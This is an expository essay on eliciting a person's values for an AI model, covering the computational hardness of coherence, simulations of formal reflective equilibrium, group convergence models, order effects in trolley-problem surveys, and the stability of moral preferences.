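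Thagard and Verbeurgt went further and concluded that exact solutions would presumably take exponential time, in which each extra element multiplies the work by a fixed factor. This doesn't follow even if no fast solution exists, because some rates of growth lie between polynomial and exponential. A separate conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, stated that exponential time is needed for 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a certain kind of logical formula true. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes.

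The new algorithm doesn't speed up every problem in the family. For example, it doesn't speed up planning a salesman's shortest route, because translating that problem into 3-SAT makes it too large. Coherence problems translate much better when each element has only a few links and the weights are small whole numbers, because the formula then grows in proportion to the network. The refutation therefore means that exact solutions for such networks don't have to take exponential time.

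In practice it makes no difference. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever outperform the standard method in existing solvers.

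### When topics can be settled separately

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so Dana's commitments may be much easier to handle. According to *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025), coherence problems can be solved exactly at useful sizes and approximately at larger ones. The paper also suggests breaking a large problem into levels or stages, as people seem to do, rather than solving ever larger networks all at once.

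Suppose Dana has fifty commitments in ten groups of five, with no links between groups. The best position on feedback and the best position on her calendar, for example, together make up the best position on both. A computer can therefore find the best overall split by solving each group separately. Each group has only 32 splits, so the computer checks 320 in total instead of about 10¹⁵.

If groups are linked, settling each one separately lowers W by at most the total weight of the links between them. Settling them separately already maximizes W within each group, so a joint solution can gain only from the links between groups. If the best overall W is 200 and those links have a total weight of 4, settling the groups separately gives at least 196. The case for piecewise elicitation depends on topics being roughly independent, and the total weight of the links between them measures how independent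 they are.

The result supports only dealing with one topic at a time. Dana's principles about stakes and strangers belong to the same topic, and handling them one at a time led to the worse split.

### What the 0.878 guarantee means

For larger networks, Thagard and Verbeurgt's fifth algorithm, **semidefinite programming**, guarantees an average W of at least 0.878 times the best possible. Michel Goemans and David Williamson devised it for MAX CUT in 1994, when the best known guarantee was 0.5, which even random guessing achieves because it satisfies each constraint half the time.

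The algorithm first makes the choice between accepting and rejecting each element more gradual by representing the element as an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in a space with many dimensions. If the angle between two arrows is θ, a negative constraint between them contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 of its weight, which is all of it when they point in opposite directions and none when they point the same way. A positive constraint contributes (1 + cos θ)/2. This version of the problem can be solved quickly, unlike the original. An extra arrow stands for "accepted", and favoured elements have a positive link to it.

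The algorithm then cuts the space in two with a random flat surface through the point where the arrows start. Elements on the same side as the "accepted" arrow go into A, and the rest go into R. The chance that the cut separates two arrows is θ divided by 180°. At 134°, a negative constraint contributes 0.847 of its weight to the total in the arrow problem, but the cut satisfies it only 74.4% of the time. Dividing 0.744 by 0.847 gives 0.878, and no angle gives a lower ratio. The best arrangement of arrows always has a total at least as high as the W of the best real split, so the average W after cutting is at least 0.878 times the highest possible W.

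In Dana's case the best W is 7, so the average has to be at least 6.15. No split scores between 6 and 7, so the algorithm must find the best split at least some of the time.

No fast algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction for every network unless P equals NP. This follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to satisfy even a few equations in certain systems where nearly all could hold at once. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Podcast about the Topic* that the proof makes it NP-hard to improve even slightly on semidefinite programming for a range of optimisation problems. MAX CUT is one of them, so the limit applies to coherence too.

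The guarantee applies only to the score, but an assistant acts on the commitments. Suppose the best split of a large network has a W of 100, and the network's only favoured element is a judgement with a weight of 1, which this split accepts. Reversing every element lowers W to 99. The new split is 99% as coherent as the best, yet Dana would now reject everything she had accepted. Blokpoel and van Rooij note that no fast algorithm can be guaranteed to get all but a fixed number of elements right, again unless P equals NP. This limit is more serious for elicitation than the one on W, because a high coherence score would be of little use to Dana if her assistant had the wrong principles.

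### Can heuristics explain coherence?

Thagard and Verbeurgt also meant their model to describe how people think. Van Rooij and Wright object, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, that if the problem has no fast solution, people can't be finding the most coherent split in every case. So either the model is wrong about what people do, or the networks people face have some special property that makes the problem easy, which still needs to be identified.

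Thagard and Verbeurgt instead offer heuristics, quick methods that often but not always find the best split. Van Rooij and Wright reply that this doesn't explain how people maximise coherence, because a person who follows a heuristic isn't maximising coherence when it misses the best split. In a longer paper, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham call such explanations "dysfunctional" and recommend revising the theory of what people compute. One such revision would be to assume that commitments form small, separate groups, since people could then always find the best split within each group.

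This objection is weaker against elicitation, because a designer can try to find a coherent set of commitments without claiming that people find one the same way. Van Rooij and Wright themselves distinguish attempting a computation from explaining how someone else performs it. But defenders of holistic elicitation often want to say that the result is what Dana would have concluded after enough reflection. If she reflects more or less incrementally, she might have ended up with the strangers principle. The designer would then need another reason to prefer the stakes principle, such as Dana agreeing that it fits her judgements better once she sees both positions.

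Their other objection is about circularity. Critics of coherence theories complain that beliefs get their support from each other. Thagard and Verbeurgt answer that their algorithms assess all the elements together, so no chain of support goes round in a circle. Van Rooij and Wright argue that this doesn't help, because the order of processing doesn't affect whether anything outside the network supports it. A pure problem, they say, would still justify opposite sets of beliefs equally well. Favouring some elements helps, but only if there is a good reason to favour them.

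### Who sets the weights?

In science, it is natural to favour the results of observation and experiment, since the world partly causes them. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that ethics is harder. They give the example of the judgement that people may eat some animals but not other people, and say it isn't obvious what would justify a moral judgement reached through coherence. Facts can help where a moral view depends on them, as Dana's views on feedback partly do. But her judgement that the gentle reply was right is not an observation of anything outside her, and giving it a weight of 1 assumes that it deserves that weight.

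That number can change the outcome. The strangers principle had no weight of its own in the example. If Dana felt strongly enough to give it a weight of 2, the best split that accepts it and rejects its rival, the stakes principle, would score 8 and win. The weight of a conflict matters too. If a designer didn't notice that the two principles were rivals and left out the negative constraint, the best split would accept both, leaving unsettled what the assistant should do about the poem on the public forum.

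Dana could set the weights herself, but fifty commitments form 1,225 pairs, and asking her about each pair would require a long piecewise interview before any holistic revision could begin. Her answers would also be commitments, which she might want to revise. If the designer sets the weights instead, the result partly reflects the designer's view of how much kindness should count against candour.

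A language model could propose the links. Huntsman and Thomas (2025) generated sets of statements from known networks of constraints, then tested whether language models could reconstruct the networks from the statements in plain language. The results were promising, especially for models built for reasoning. The researchers could check the reconstructions against the original networks, but there is no similar reference for checking how strongly Dana holds a principle.

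The designer can still find out which weights matter. In the example, the stakes principle wins as long as the strangers principle's own weight is below 1, and the two tie at exactly 1. The assistant therefore only needs to know whether Dana would put that weight above or below 1. It could ask her whether she would still want blunt comments on the forum poem just because strangers will read it, even with nothing at stake.

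## Whether step-by-step revision reaches the best overall view

In the four-element example, Dana could judge each change correctly and still miss the better position. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to run the procedure on many sets of commitments and compare the position each run reaches with the best one available. A group of philosophers in Switzerland and Germany has done this with computer simulations.

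### Commitments, theory and score

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) models a topic as a list of sentences and their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. A person accepts some sentences, rejects others and has no view on the rest. These commitments may contain a hidden contradiction. The person also has a theory, a consistent set of principles from the same list, along with everything those principles imply. Because an argument can have several premises, the model can represent the circle of apples, prunes and pears, which Thagard and Verbeurgt's pairwise links could not.

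The score for a set of commitments and a theory is

Z = a_A × account + a_S × systematicity + a_F × faithfulness

where the three weights add up to 1. If the topic has n sentences, not counting negations, the terms work like this:

- Account measures how well the commitments match what the theory implies. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point, and each consequence of the theory on which the person has no view costs 0.3. Account is 1 − (points / n)².
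- Systematicity rewards a theory for implying a lot from few principles. It is 1 − ((principles − 1) / consequences)², where the consequences include the principles themselves.
- Faithfulness measures how much of their starting position the person has kept. It is 1 − (initial commitments dropped or reversed / n)². New commitments cost nothing.

The process starts from the person's initial commitments. It holds them fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z, then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything, which is called a fixed point. The process always stops because every change raises Z and there are only finitely many states.

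### Dana's five judgements

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the process with abstract sentences. Their case C has two rival principles and five judgements, which could stand for Dana's views. Under the draft principle, the assistant should be blunt about unfinished writing and gentle about finished writing. Under the strangers principle, which is broader here than before, it should be blunt about anything strangers will see and gentle about anything only friends will see. Dana starts with all five judgements and no view on either principle.

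| Dana's judgement | Draft principle | Strangers principle |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt about an unfinished study plan that only she will see | Implies it | Doesn't apply |
| Gentle about a finished poem on a public forum | Implies it | Contradicts it |
| Blunt about an unfinished job application | Implies it | Implies it |
| Gentle about a half-written story for friends | Contradicts it | Implies it |
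| Blunt about her outfit for a job interview | Doesn't apply | Implies it |

The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The process then runs as follows:

| Step | What changes | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theory becomes the strangers principle plus the study-plan judgement | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.9705 |
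| 2 | Dana accepts the strangers principle, rejects the draft principle and reverses her view of the poem | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.9867 |
| 3 | The theory loses the study-plan judgement | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.9908 |
| 4 | Dana gives up her view of the study plan | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.9918 |

Steps 5 and 6 change nothing, so this is a fixed point. It is also a global optimum.

The study-plan judgement enters the theory at step 1 and leaves it at step 3. At step 1, leaving it out would have lost 0.030 in account and gained only 0.011 in systematicity. By step 3 the theory fits everything else Dana believes and, since the formula squares the penalties, a single mismatch loses only 0.007, which the gain from a simpler theory now outweighs.

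In the last step, Dana drops her view of the study plan. This is a narrow gain, because it adds 0.0071 in account and loses 0.0061 in faithfulness. If the weights were 0.12 on faithfulness and 0.53 on systematicity, she would keep that view, although no principle supported it.

Step 1 also involves luck, because the draft principle plus the judgement about the outfit would have scored just as well, and the computer breaks ties at random. If it had picked that option, Dana would have ended with the draft principle and the same final score. She would then want a gentle reply about the poem and a blunt one about the story, the reverse of what she wants now. An interviewer who noticed the tie could ask her about it.

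A single judgement is enough to break this tie. In another example, Dana starts with the opposite view about the story, and the process settles on the draft principle. The process can also overturn a principle that the person held from the start. In a further example, Dana begins by accepting the strangers principle along with her judgements about the study plan, the poem and the application. The principle contradicts her judgement about the poem, and she eventually keeps that judgement and gives up the principle.

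### 95% on one small network

Beisbart and colleagues then ran two sets of 500 simulations. In the first, they kept this network of seven sentences and the same weights but drew the initial commitments at random. The process ended at a global optimum 95% of the time. In the second, they used the initial commitments from their worked examples and varied the weights at random. The process then reached a global optimum 88% of the time.

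They also applied a stricter standard, full reflective equilibrium, which requires the state to be a global optimum and the theory to imply exactly what the person accepts. Of the runs that reached a global optimum, 75% met this standard in the first set and 65% in the second.

These figures give some reason to hope that mutual adjustment leads to a good overall view. But all 1,000 runs used one simple network with two rival principles, and each step could replace the whole theory or all of the commitments, which people don't do when they revise their values in an interview.

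### Changing one sentence at a time

*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) reports the closest formal test of whether small steps are enough to reach the best overall view. It compares the original process, which searches every possible set of commitments or every possible theory at each step, with one that can change the person's attitude to only one sentence at a time. If there are seven sentences, and Dana can accept, reject or leave open each one, the original process searches 3⁷ = 2,187 sets of commitments, while the one-sentence process has 15 options because it can change any of the seven attitudes in two ways or change nothing.

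Both processes allow earlier answers to be revised, so the test compares the size of the steps. It doesn't cover the strictest kind of piecewise elicitation, in which each answer is final.

Freivogel and Cacean generated 200 random networks of arguments with six to nine sentences each, and 20 random sets of initial commitments for each size of network. They tried 36 weightings and two ways of counting penalties, the original squared one and a proportional one in which every mismatch adds the same penalty. This made 576,000 set-ups. They followed every way of breaking ties, except in 2,765 set-ups where the computation took too long.

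| Process | Penalties | End points that were global optima | Global optima that the process reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-set | Squared | 76% | 49% |
| Whole-set | Proportional | 73% | 33% |
| One-sentence | Proportional | 45% | 14% |
| One-sentence | Squared | 33% | 27% |

On average, the whole-set process ended at a best view about three times in four, while the one-sentence process did so between a third and just under half of the time. The table counts each distinct end point once. Counting every run instead raises the two one-sentence figures to 35% and 54% and hardly changes the others.

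The last column matters because there is often more than one best view. More than half of the set-ups had several global optima, and the average was about five. A process that reaches only some of them in effect rules out equally good views without anyone knowing. Even the best process missed half of them, so Dana might never hear of an alternative she would have liked better.

The one-sentence process also got worse as the number of sentences rose from six to nine, while the success rate of the whole-set process stayed about level. Freivogel and Cacean find this worrying because people would need small steps most when a topic is large.

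Dependence between commitments seems to matter too. When most arguments have two premises, a person often has to change several views together to gain anything. With squared penalties and weights of 0.2 on account, 0.4 on systematicity and 0.4 on faithfulness, the whole-set process led by 21 percentage points in the networks with the fewest premises per argument and by 60 points in those with the most. The number of premises had less effect with proportional penalties, and the random networks varied so much that the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, a larger lead with more premises is what we would expect if the case for holistic elicitation is right.

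### When small steps do as well

The averages hide large differences between weightings. These are some of the results, again as the share of end points that were global optima:

| Penalties | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Whole-set | One-sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 66% | 66% |
| Squared | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 57% | 54% |
| Squared | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 64% | 22% |
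| Proportional | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 21% | 38% |
| Proportional | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50% | 8% |
| Proportional | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 100% | 100% |

The weights in Dana's example lie midway between those in the first two rows, so with roughly the weights that the model's inventors chose, revising in small steps makes the result almost no worse. Those rows also give reason for caution about the 95% figure, because with the same squared penalties and nearly the same weights, the whole-set process did much worse on random networks than on the original one.

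In the third row, where the weights are closer to equal, the whole-set process succeeded almost three times as often. A designer who wants to respect what Dana first said will probably give faithfulness a weight above 0.1, so this row may be more relevant to elicitation than the first two.

Across all the weightings in which systematicity counted for more than account, one-sentence runs with proportional penalties were more likely to end at a global optimum than runs of any other variant. This is partly because some of these problems are easy. When penalties are proportional and faithfulness outweighs account, as in the last row, the best view keeps everything the person said at the start, so small steps do well because Dana's original judgements hardly need revising.

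A defender of either approach could therefore pick weights that suit them. Beisbart and colleagues accept that the method doesn't determine the weights, and point out that philosophers have debated for decades whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative without specifying how much faithfulness should count. They leave open whether the weights should be the same for everyone, depend on the topic or be up to the person. If they are up to the person, Dana's weights have to be elicited too.

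### 850 billion candidates per step

The whole-set process is infeasible for most real topics because each extra sentence triples the number of possible sets of commitments. A reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem uses 25 sentences, so the process has about 850 billion candidate sets to check each time it revises the commitments. A computer checking a billion sets a second would need 14 minutes. With 50 sentences, it would need about 23 million years. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) mentions an even larger application, about a principle of precaution, with more than a hundred elements.

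The one-sentence process has only 51 candidates to check for 25 sentences, and 101 for 50. Intermediate searches are also possible. With 50 sentences, changing up to two attitudes at once gives 5,001 candidates, and changing up to five gives about 72 million. A computer could check either number in well under a second. Freivogel and Cacean suggest deeper searches like these, and also letting the process back out of dead ends, but they did not test how much either would help.

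The whole-set process is also limited, because it never changes the theory and the commitments at the same time. Freivogel and Cacean compare the possible states to squares on a chessboard, with a theory for each column and a set of commitments for each row. Each step can only reach squares in the current row or column. Suppose the draft principle with matching commitments scores 0.97, the strangers principle with its own matching commitments scores 0.99, and either principle with the other's commitments scores 0.90. If Dana is at 0.97, changing only her principle or only her commitments would lower her score to 0.90, so she stays where she is, even though changing both at once would raise it to 0.99.

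This limits what the comparison can show about holistic elicitation. The 73% and 76% figures come from a process that revises half of a person's outlook at a time. Exhaustive search would always find the best overall view, but it would take even more work.

### What the score can't settle

Networks of six to nine sentences are much smaller than any a real interview would produce, and that range is too narrow to extrapolate the trend to fifty sentences. The simulated arguments were also random, while a real person's views may be less connected across topics and more interconnected within each topic.

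The percentages also count near misses and bad misses the same way. A run that stopped after step 3 of Dana's example would fail the test by 0.001 and leave her with one unexplained opinion about a study plan. Another run might fail by as small a margin but leave her with the wrong principle.

The simulations measure success by Z, but nobody has shown that a higher Z means a better description of what someone values. Dana's two possible end points have the same score but imply opposite advice about her poem and her story. The formula for systematicity also gives the maximum score to any theory with a single principle, however little that principle explains. The model treats all commitments as equally firm, although Dana may be certain about the job application and only mildly attached to her view of the outfit. Beisbart and colleagues say they left out weights for individual commitments to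 keep the model simple, and that these would be easy to add.

*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) makes a related point about training language models. Optimisation finds a solution to an objective that someone has already specified, whereas reflective equilibrium involves revising and reconciling principles and judgements. On that view, if a computer found the global optimum for Dana, it would have solved an optimisation problem, but Dana would not have reflected on anything.

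Whether that matters depends on why equilibrium is valuable, a question Beisbart and colleagues raise but don't settle. If its value lies in the final state, any reliable way of reaching that state will do, and software that searches more widely than Dana can is an improvement. But if going through the process is part of what justifies the result, the software can at most suggest where she should look. Beisbart and colleagues mostly assume the first answer in their own approach, as does anyone who tests a method by counting global optima.

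### Ten people, up to ten equilibria

Even if each person reaches an equilibrium, the group may not share one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated groups of ten people who consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. A principle covers a central case and every case that differs from it in no more than a certain share of features.

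Suppose the central case for Dana's principle of bluntness is her job application, which is high-stakes, unfinished, not written for pleasure, and will be read by strangers. The principle also covers cases that differ from the application in at most one of these four features. Now she considers an unfinished, low-stakes poem that she is writing for fun and that strangers will read. It differs in two features, the stakes and the purpose, so her principle implies a gentle response, but she intuitively favors a blunt one.

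Dana can ignore the intuition, put the case off, raise her tolerance or move the central case. She can move it in two equally small ways, by changing the stakes to low or the purpose to pleasure. Either change makes the principle cover the poem, but only the first makes it call for bluntness about a finished, low-stakes advertisement for her old bicycle, which strangers will read and which she didn't write for pleasure. Two copies of Dana with the same history and the same intuition could therefore end up with different principles without either making a mistake.

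The simulated people never reopen a case once they have accepted or rejected it, and every later change to the principle must be consistent with those verdicts. This is the strictest form of piecewise elicitation. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the simulation so that each person is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of their own.

When the ten people started with little in common, they reached close to ten different equilibria. Starting from the same principle helped, but they still diverged, and more so when they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict between an intuition and a principle was another chance to choose differently. People who mostly adjusted their tolerance agreed more often than people who mostly moved the central case, though some of those adjusting their tolerance became so strict that their principle no longer covered anything.

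The groups did well at reaching agreement only when their members had the same starting principle, habits for resolving conflicts, ranking of the features, number of cases they had intuitions about, and order of cases. Even then, agreement wasn't guaranteed. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are unlikely to have this much in common. They argue that the choices the method leaves open are enough to produce divergence, contrary to Kelly and McGrath, who attributed it to different starting points.

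The simulations had no version with open verdicts, so we can't tell whether closing the verdicts caused the low agreement. Freivogel's study left everything open, using the whole-set process on random networks of seven sentences, and found more agreement, though far from complete. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium, 77% led to only one. When two people with different starting points each had a single full equilibrium, they reached the same one 27% of the time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against ranking the two models because the models represent cases and principles so differently.

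Identical views may be too strict a standard, so Freivogel also checked whether two people could combine their commitments without contradiction. The share of pairs that could rose from 7% before adjustment to 31% after. In one network, the 1,143 starting points that led to full equilibrium reached only 22 end points. So mutual adjustment rules out many combinations of views, but it rules out very little about any single question. In all 30 networks that Freivogel examined this way, every sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation to another.

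### Models in which people compare notes

Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), introducing a journal collection on reflective equilibrium, describe several newer models. In one, by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, people see how others have classified a case and treat those verdicts as precedents, mainly to break ties between a principle and an intuition. Groups with more connections between people were more likely to settle on one principle. *Precedent and rest stop convergence in reflective equilibrium* studies a smaller part of the problem, in which people start with identical commitments and only have to find the rule behind them. Without precedents, even these people reach agreement only under implausible assumptions.

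For elicitation, this kind of agreement is hard to interpret. If Dana adopts other people's verdicts whenever she is torn, the group converges faster, but a designer can no longer tell how much of the result comes from Dana's own values.

Richard Lohse adapted the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model to people who can't survey every theory and must revise piecemeal. He used it to study Rawls's hope for shared political principles. Agreement became more likely when more of the citizens' moral doctrines implied those principles, as Rawls had suspected. This suggests that small steps can lead people to a shared principle when most of their starting points already support it.

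Finnur Dellsén's model is closer to the Bayesian learner in the mixed position. A person is in equilibrium if their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and everything they accept follows from the comprehensive theory that those beliefs support best. This defines equilibrium without the weights in Z, but someone like Dana, who starts with commitments that contradict each other, would still need a procedure for reaching it.

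## Whether the order of questions changes the values recorded

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked academics to rate two acts that kill one person to save five. One was diverting a runaway boxcar, and the other was pushing someone in front of it. Of those who read about diverting first, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who read about pushing first. The researchers assigned the order at random, so the gap of 21 percentage points is an order effect, a difference in answers caused only by the order of the questions.

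Pollsters know that earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. CBS News explains that people are less willing to say they approve of abortion in general just after saying they would allow it in specific circumstances. Dana's interviewer could cause a similar effect by asking about her story and her job application before asking for a rule. Totals can hide the effect. In one Gallup poll, 54% of Americans thought the Bush administration had not done enough to prevent terrorist attacks, and 62% thought this of the Clinton administration. News reports concluded that Americans blamed Clinton's more. Moore questioned that conclusion in *Which Administration Is More Culpable for Terrorist Attacks?* The totals can't settle the question because they don't show what people said about each administration before they had thought about the other.

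### The trolley problem in both orders

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman had already compared philosophers with other people in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). *The Philosopher in the Theater* (Cushman and Greene, 2011) puts the number of philosophers at about 280. When the diverting case, Switch, came first, 54% of the philosophers rated it the same as the pushing case, Push. When Push came first, 73% did. The corresponding figures were 55% and 71% for academics in other fields, and 53% and 68% for people outside universities. Order also affected philosophers about as much as everyone else in two other pairs of cases, one about a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a girl, and one about either snatching a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one.

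The later survey, from 2015, had 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, all with graduate degrees. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Half of them read a variant of Push called Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor, so nobody touches them.

| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
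| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The order of questions changed ratings of Switch the most. People who had just condemned pushing or dropping someone judged Switch a full point more harshly, while people who had just approved of Switch judged Push and Drop only a little less harshly. People therefore gave both cases the same rating more often when Switch came second. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes a stricter rule, that order affects only acts people normally accept, and only right after an act they reject. The small shifts for Push and Drop suggest that this rule is too strict, but it fits the largest effect.

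### Experts and slow answers

Some philosophers had hoped that their training would protect them from the effects of question order, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. The 2015 survey was a fair test of this argument. 77% of the philosophers said they already knew the famous puzzle it used. Half of all participants were also told to weigh arguments on both sides and imagine variants of the case, and then had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

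The instructions doubled the median time people spent on the opening case, from 49 to 98 seconds. Reflection also changed what people thought, since 39% of the reflective group rated their two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the effect of order.

They found that expertise didn't reduce the order effect either. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the cases alike in one order and 56% in the other. Among the other philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger gap may be chance. The 40% of philosophers who said they'd had a stable opinion on the puzzle before the survey were affected no less than the rest, which is a problem for any system that relies on people to report how settled their views are.

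A minute and a half is still very little reflection by the standards of reflective equilibrium. Nobody in the survey spent an evening comparing cases, reading objections and reviewing earlier ratings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they were surprised, and they still suspect that some experts are immune to order effects.

### Does the order reach the principles?

A holistic interviewer will care most whether order also changes people's principles. Both surveys ended by asking about the Doctrine of Double Effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Anyone who accepts the doctrine has a reason to rate Push worse than Switch.

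*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that in the earlier survey, after every philosopher had read every case, 62% endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first and 46% if they had seen Push first. The gap was larger when the order of the drunk-driver cases favored the same answer. The doctrine was endorsed by 70% of philosophers when both pairs were ordered to make people treat the cases differently, and by 28% when both were ordered the other way. Among those with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

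Cushman and Greene think people do move towards reflective equilibrium as their intuitions and principles compete. They take the survey to show that the intuitions can prevail without anyone noticing. Philosophers seem to have rated the cases partly according to the order in which they saw them, then accepted whichever principle fitted their ratings.

The 2015 survey did not replicate this effect. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine 59% of the time after seeing Switch first and 62% of the time after seeing Push or Drop first, a difference that could easily be chance. But the later survey also dropped the drunk-driver cases, added puzzles about risk and made half the participants reflect. Only 66 philosophers who were new to this research answered under conditions close to the original, too few to tell whether the first result was due to chance.

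Another result in the same survey suggests that examples do affect which principles people accept. When asked whether it is better or worse to harm one person face to face in order to help several, 32% of the philosophers who had read Drop said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. So it is uncertain whether order affects principles, but an interviewer's choice of cases may still influence which principle people accept.

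### Learning from the earlier case

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that not every order effect is a sign of unreliable judgement. Someone who rates Switch after Push has thought about a case that someone who rates Switch first has not. If they disagree, each may be responding sensibly to what they have considered so far. Horne and Livengood call this an updating effect, and use "genuine order effect" for cases where people have considered the same things and disagree only because they met them in a different order. Reasoning, memory, perception and trust in what others say are all sensitive to what came before, so rejecting every judgement that depends on an earlier one would mean rejecting nearly all of them.

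Suppose that while picking the blunt reply about her job application, Dana realises she values criticism because she still has time to act on it. She then picks the blunt reply about her story too, which she wouldn't have done if the interviewer had asked about the story first. She has learned something about her own reasons, and the second answer is probably the better one. In experiments that Horne ran with other colleagues, people who accepted a principle of maximising overall welfare supported it less after considering a dilemma about killing one person for transplant organs. Their support stayed lower for several hours, which looks more like a change of mind than a passing mood.

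To tell learning from bias, an interviewer can ask both groups every question again after they finish. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't matter. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) describes this as the property that researchers have mostly used to test how people revise their beliefs. If people only learned from the cases, the two groups should agree once everyone has seen both cases, so any remaining gap comes from the order.

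By this test, the gap between 24% and 45% is hard to interpret, because everyone rated the opening case before reading the other one. Some people who began with Switch might have wanted to go back and rate it more harshly after reading Push. The question about the doctrine is better evidence because it came after all the cases, but the two surveys gave conflicting results on it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman have other evidence against the learning explanation, though. Order affected philosophers who already knew the trolley problem as much as it affected the others, even though those philosophers had little to learn from seeing Push a minute before Switch. Learning may still explain part of the effect among newcomers.

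An interviewer could also tell people about the order effect and see whether they stand by their answers. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog suggested this for philosophers. Schwitzgebel replied that it might weaken the effect, but might also strengthen it by making people more anxious to look consistent. Horne and Livengood accept that a person who has clearly learned something can have learned the wrong lesson. An updating effect is not by itself a reason to trust or distrust a judgement.

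### The same kidney, ten times

Some of what looks like an effect of order may be ordinary inconsistency. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested how much people's answers vary when they are asked the same question again. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, making 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, three that the researchers expected to be easy and three that they expected to divide people. The rest were mostly random.

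They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the 19 and 52 who completed at least half of the choices. When a person saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they measured stability as the share of answers that went to the patient the person chose more often. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible figure is 50%.

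In the easy cases, average stability was at least 99%. It was between 86% and 88% in the larger study's divisive cases, and 90% in the only case that really divided people in the smaller study. Boerstler and colleagues report that 10–18% of answers changed in controversial cases, but their results for these four cases range from about 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

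These figures count only departures from a person's usual choice, so they understate how often two interviews with the same person would record different answers. Based on the averages and the spread between people in the larger study, two randomly chosen answers by the same person to the same controversial case would differ about a fifth of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each person's choices in each session. To test whether a person's models matched across sessions, they compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. As a baseline, they did the same with invented answers that always followed one fixed rule.

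| Models compared | Agreement in the smaller study | Agreement in the larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The baseline shows how much of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. Models fitted to the answers of a consistent rule still disagreed on 11–12% of pairs. Models fitted to real people's answers disagreed on 19–20%, so about eight percentage points seem to reflect changes in how people chose. That estimate is rough because a different fixed rule might have given a different baseline.

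People agreed with themselves only about six points more than they agreed with strangers, but this gap understates how consistent they were. Each model in the comparison between strangers used all of a person's sessions, while each model in the comparison within one person used a single session. The single-session models had much less data and more random error, which lowered people's measured agreement with themselves.

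Carelessness doesn't explain the changes well. In one of the divisive cases, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. People changed their answers most when the two patients had nearly equal claims according to their own estimated weights. Some may have been indifferent and picked either patient, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to a patient waiting for the kidney.

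Close calls show most precisely where a person draws the line, but their answers are also the least stable. This causes trouble for a piecewise interviewer who picks informative questions. The formula for expected information gain can account for this instability, but only if the designer includes a higher error rate for close calls. In the simulations by Keswani and colleagues, active learning mostly lost its advantage when people's weights varied from question to question.

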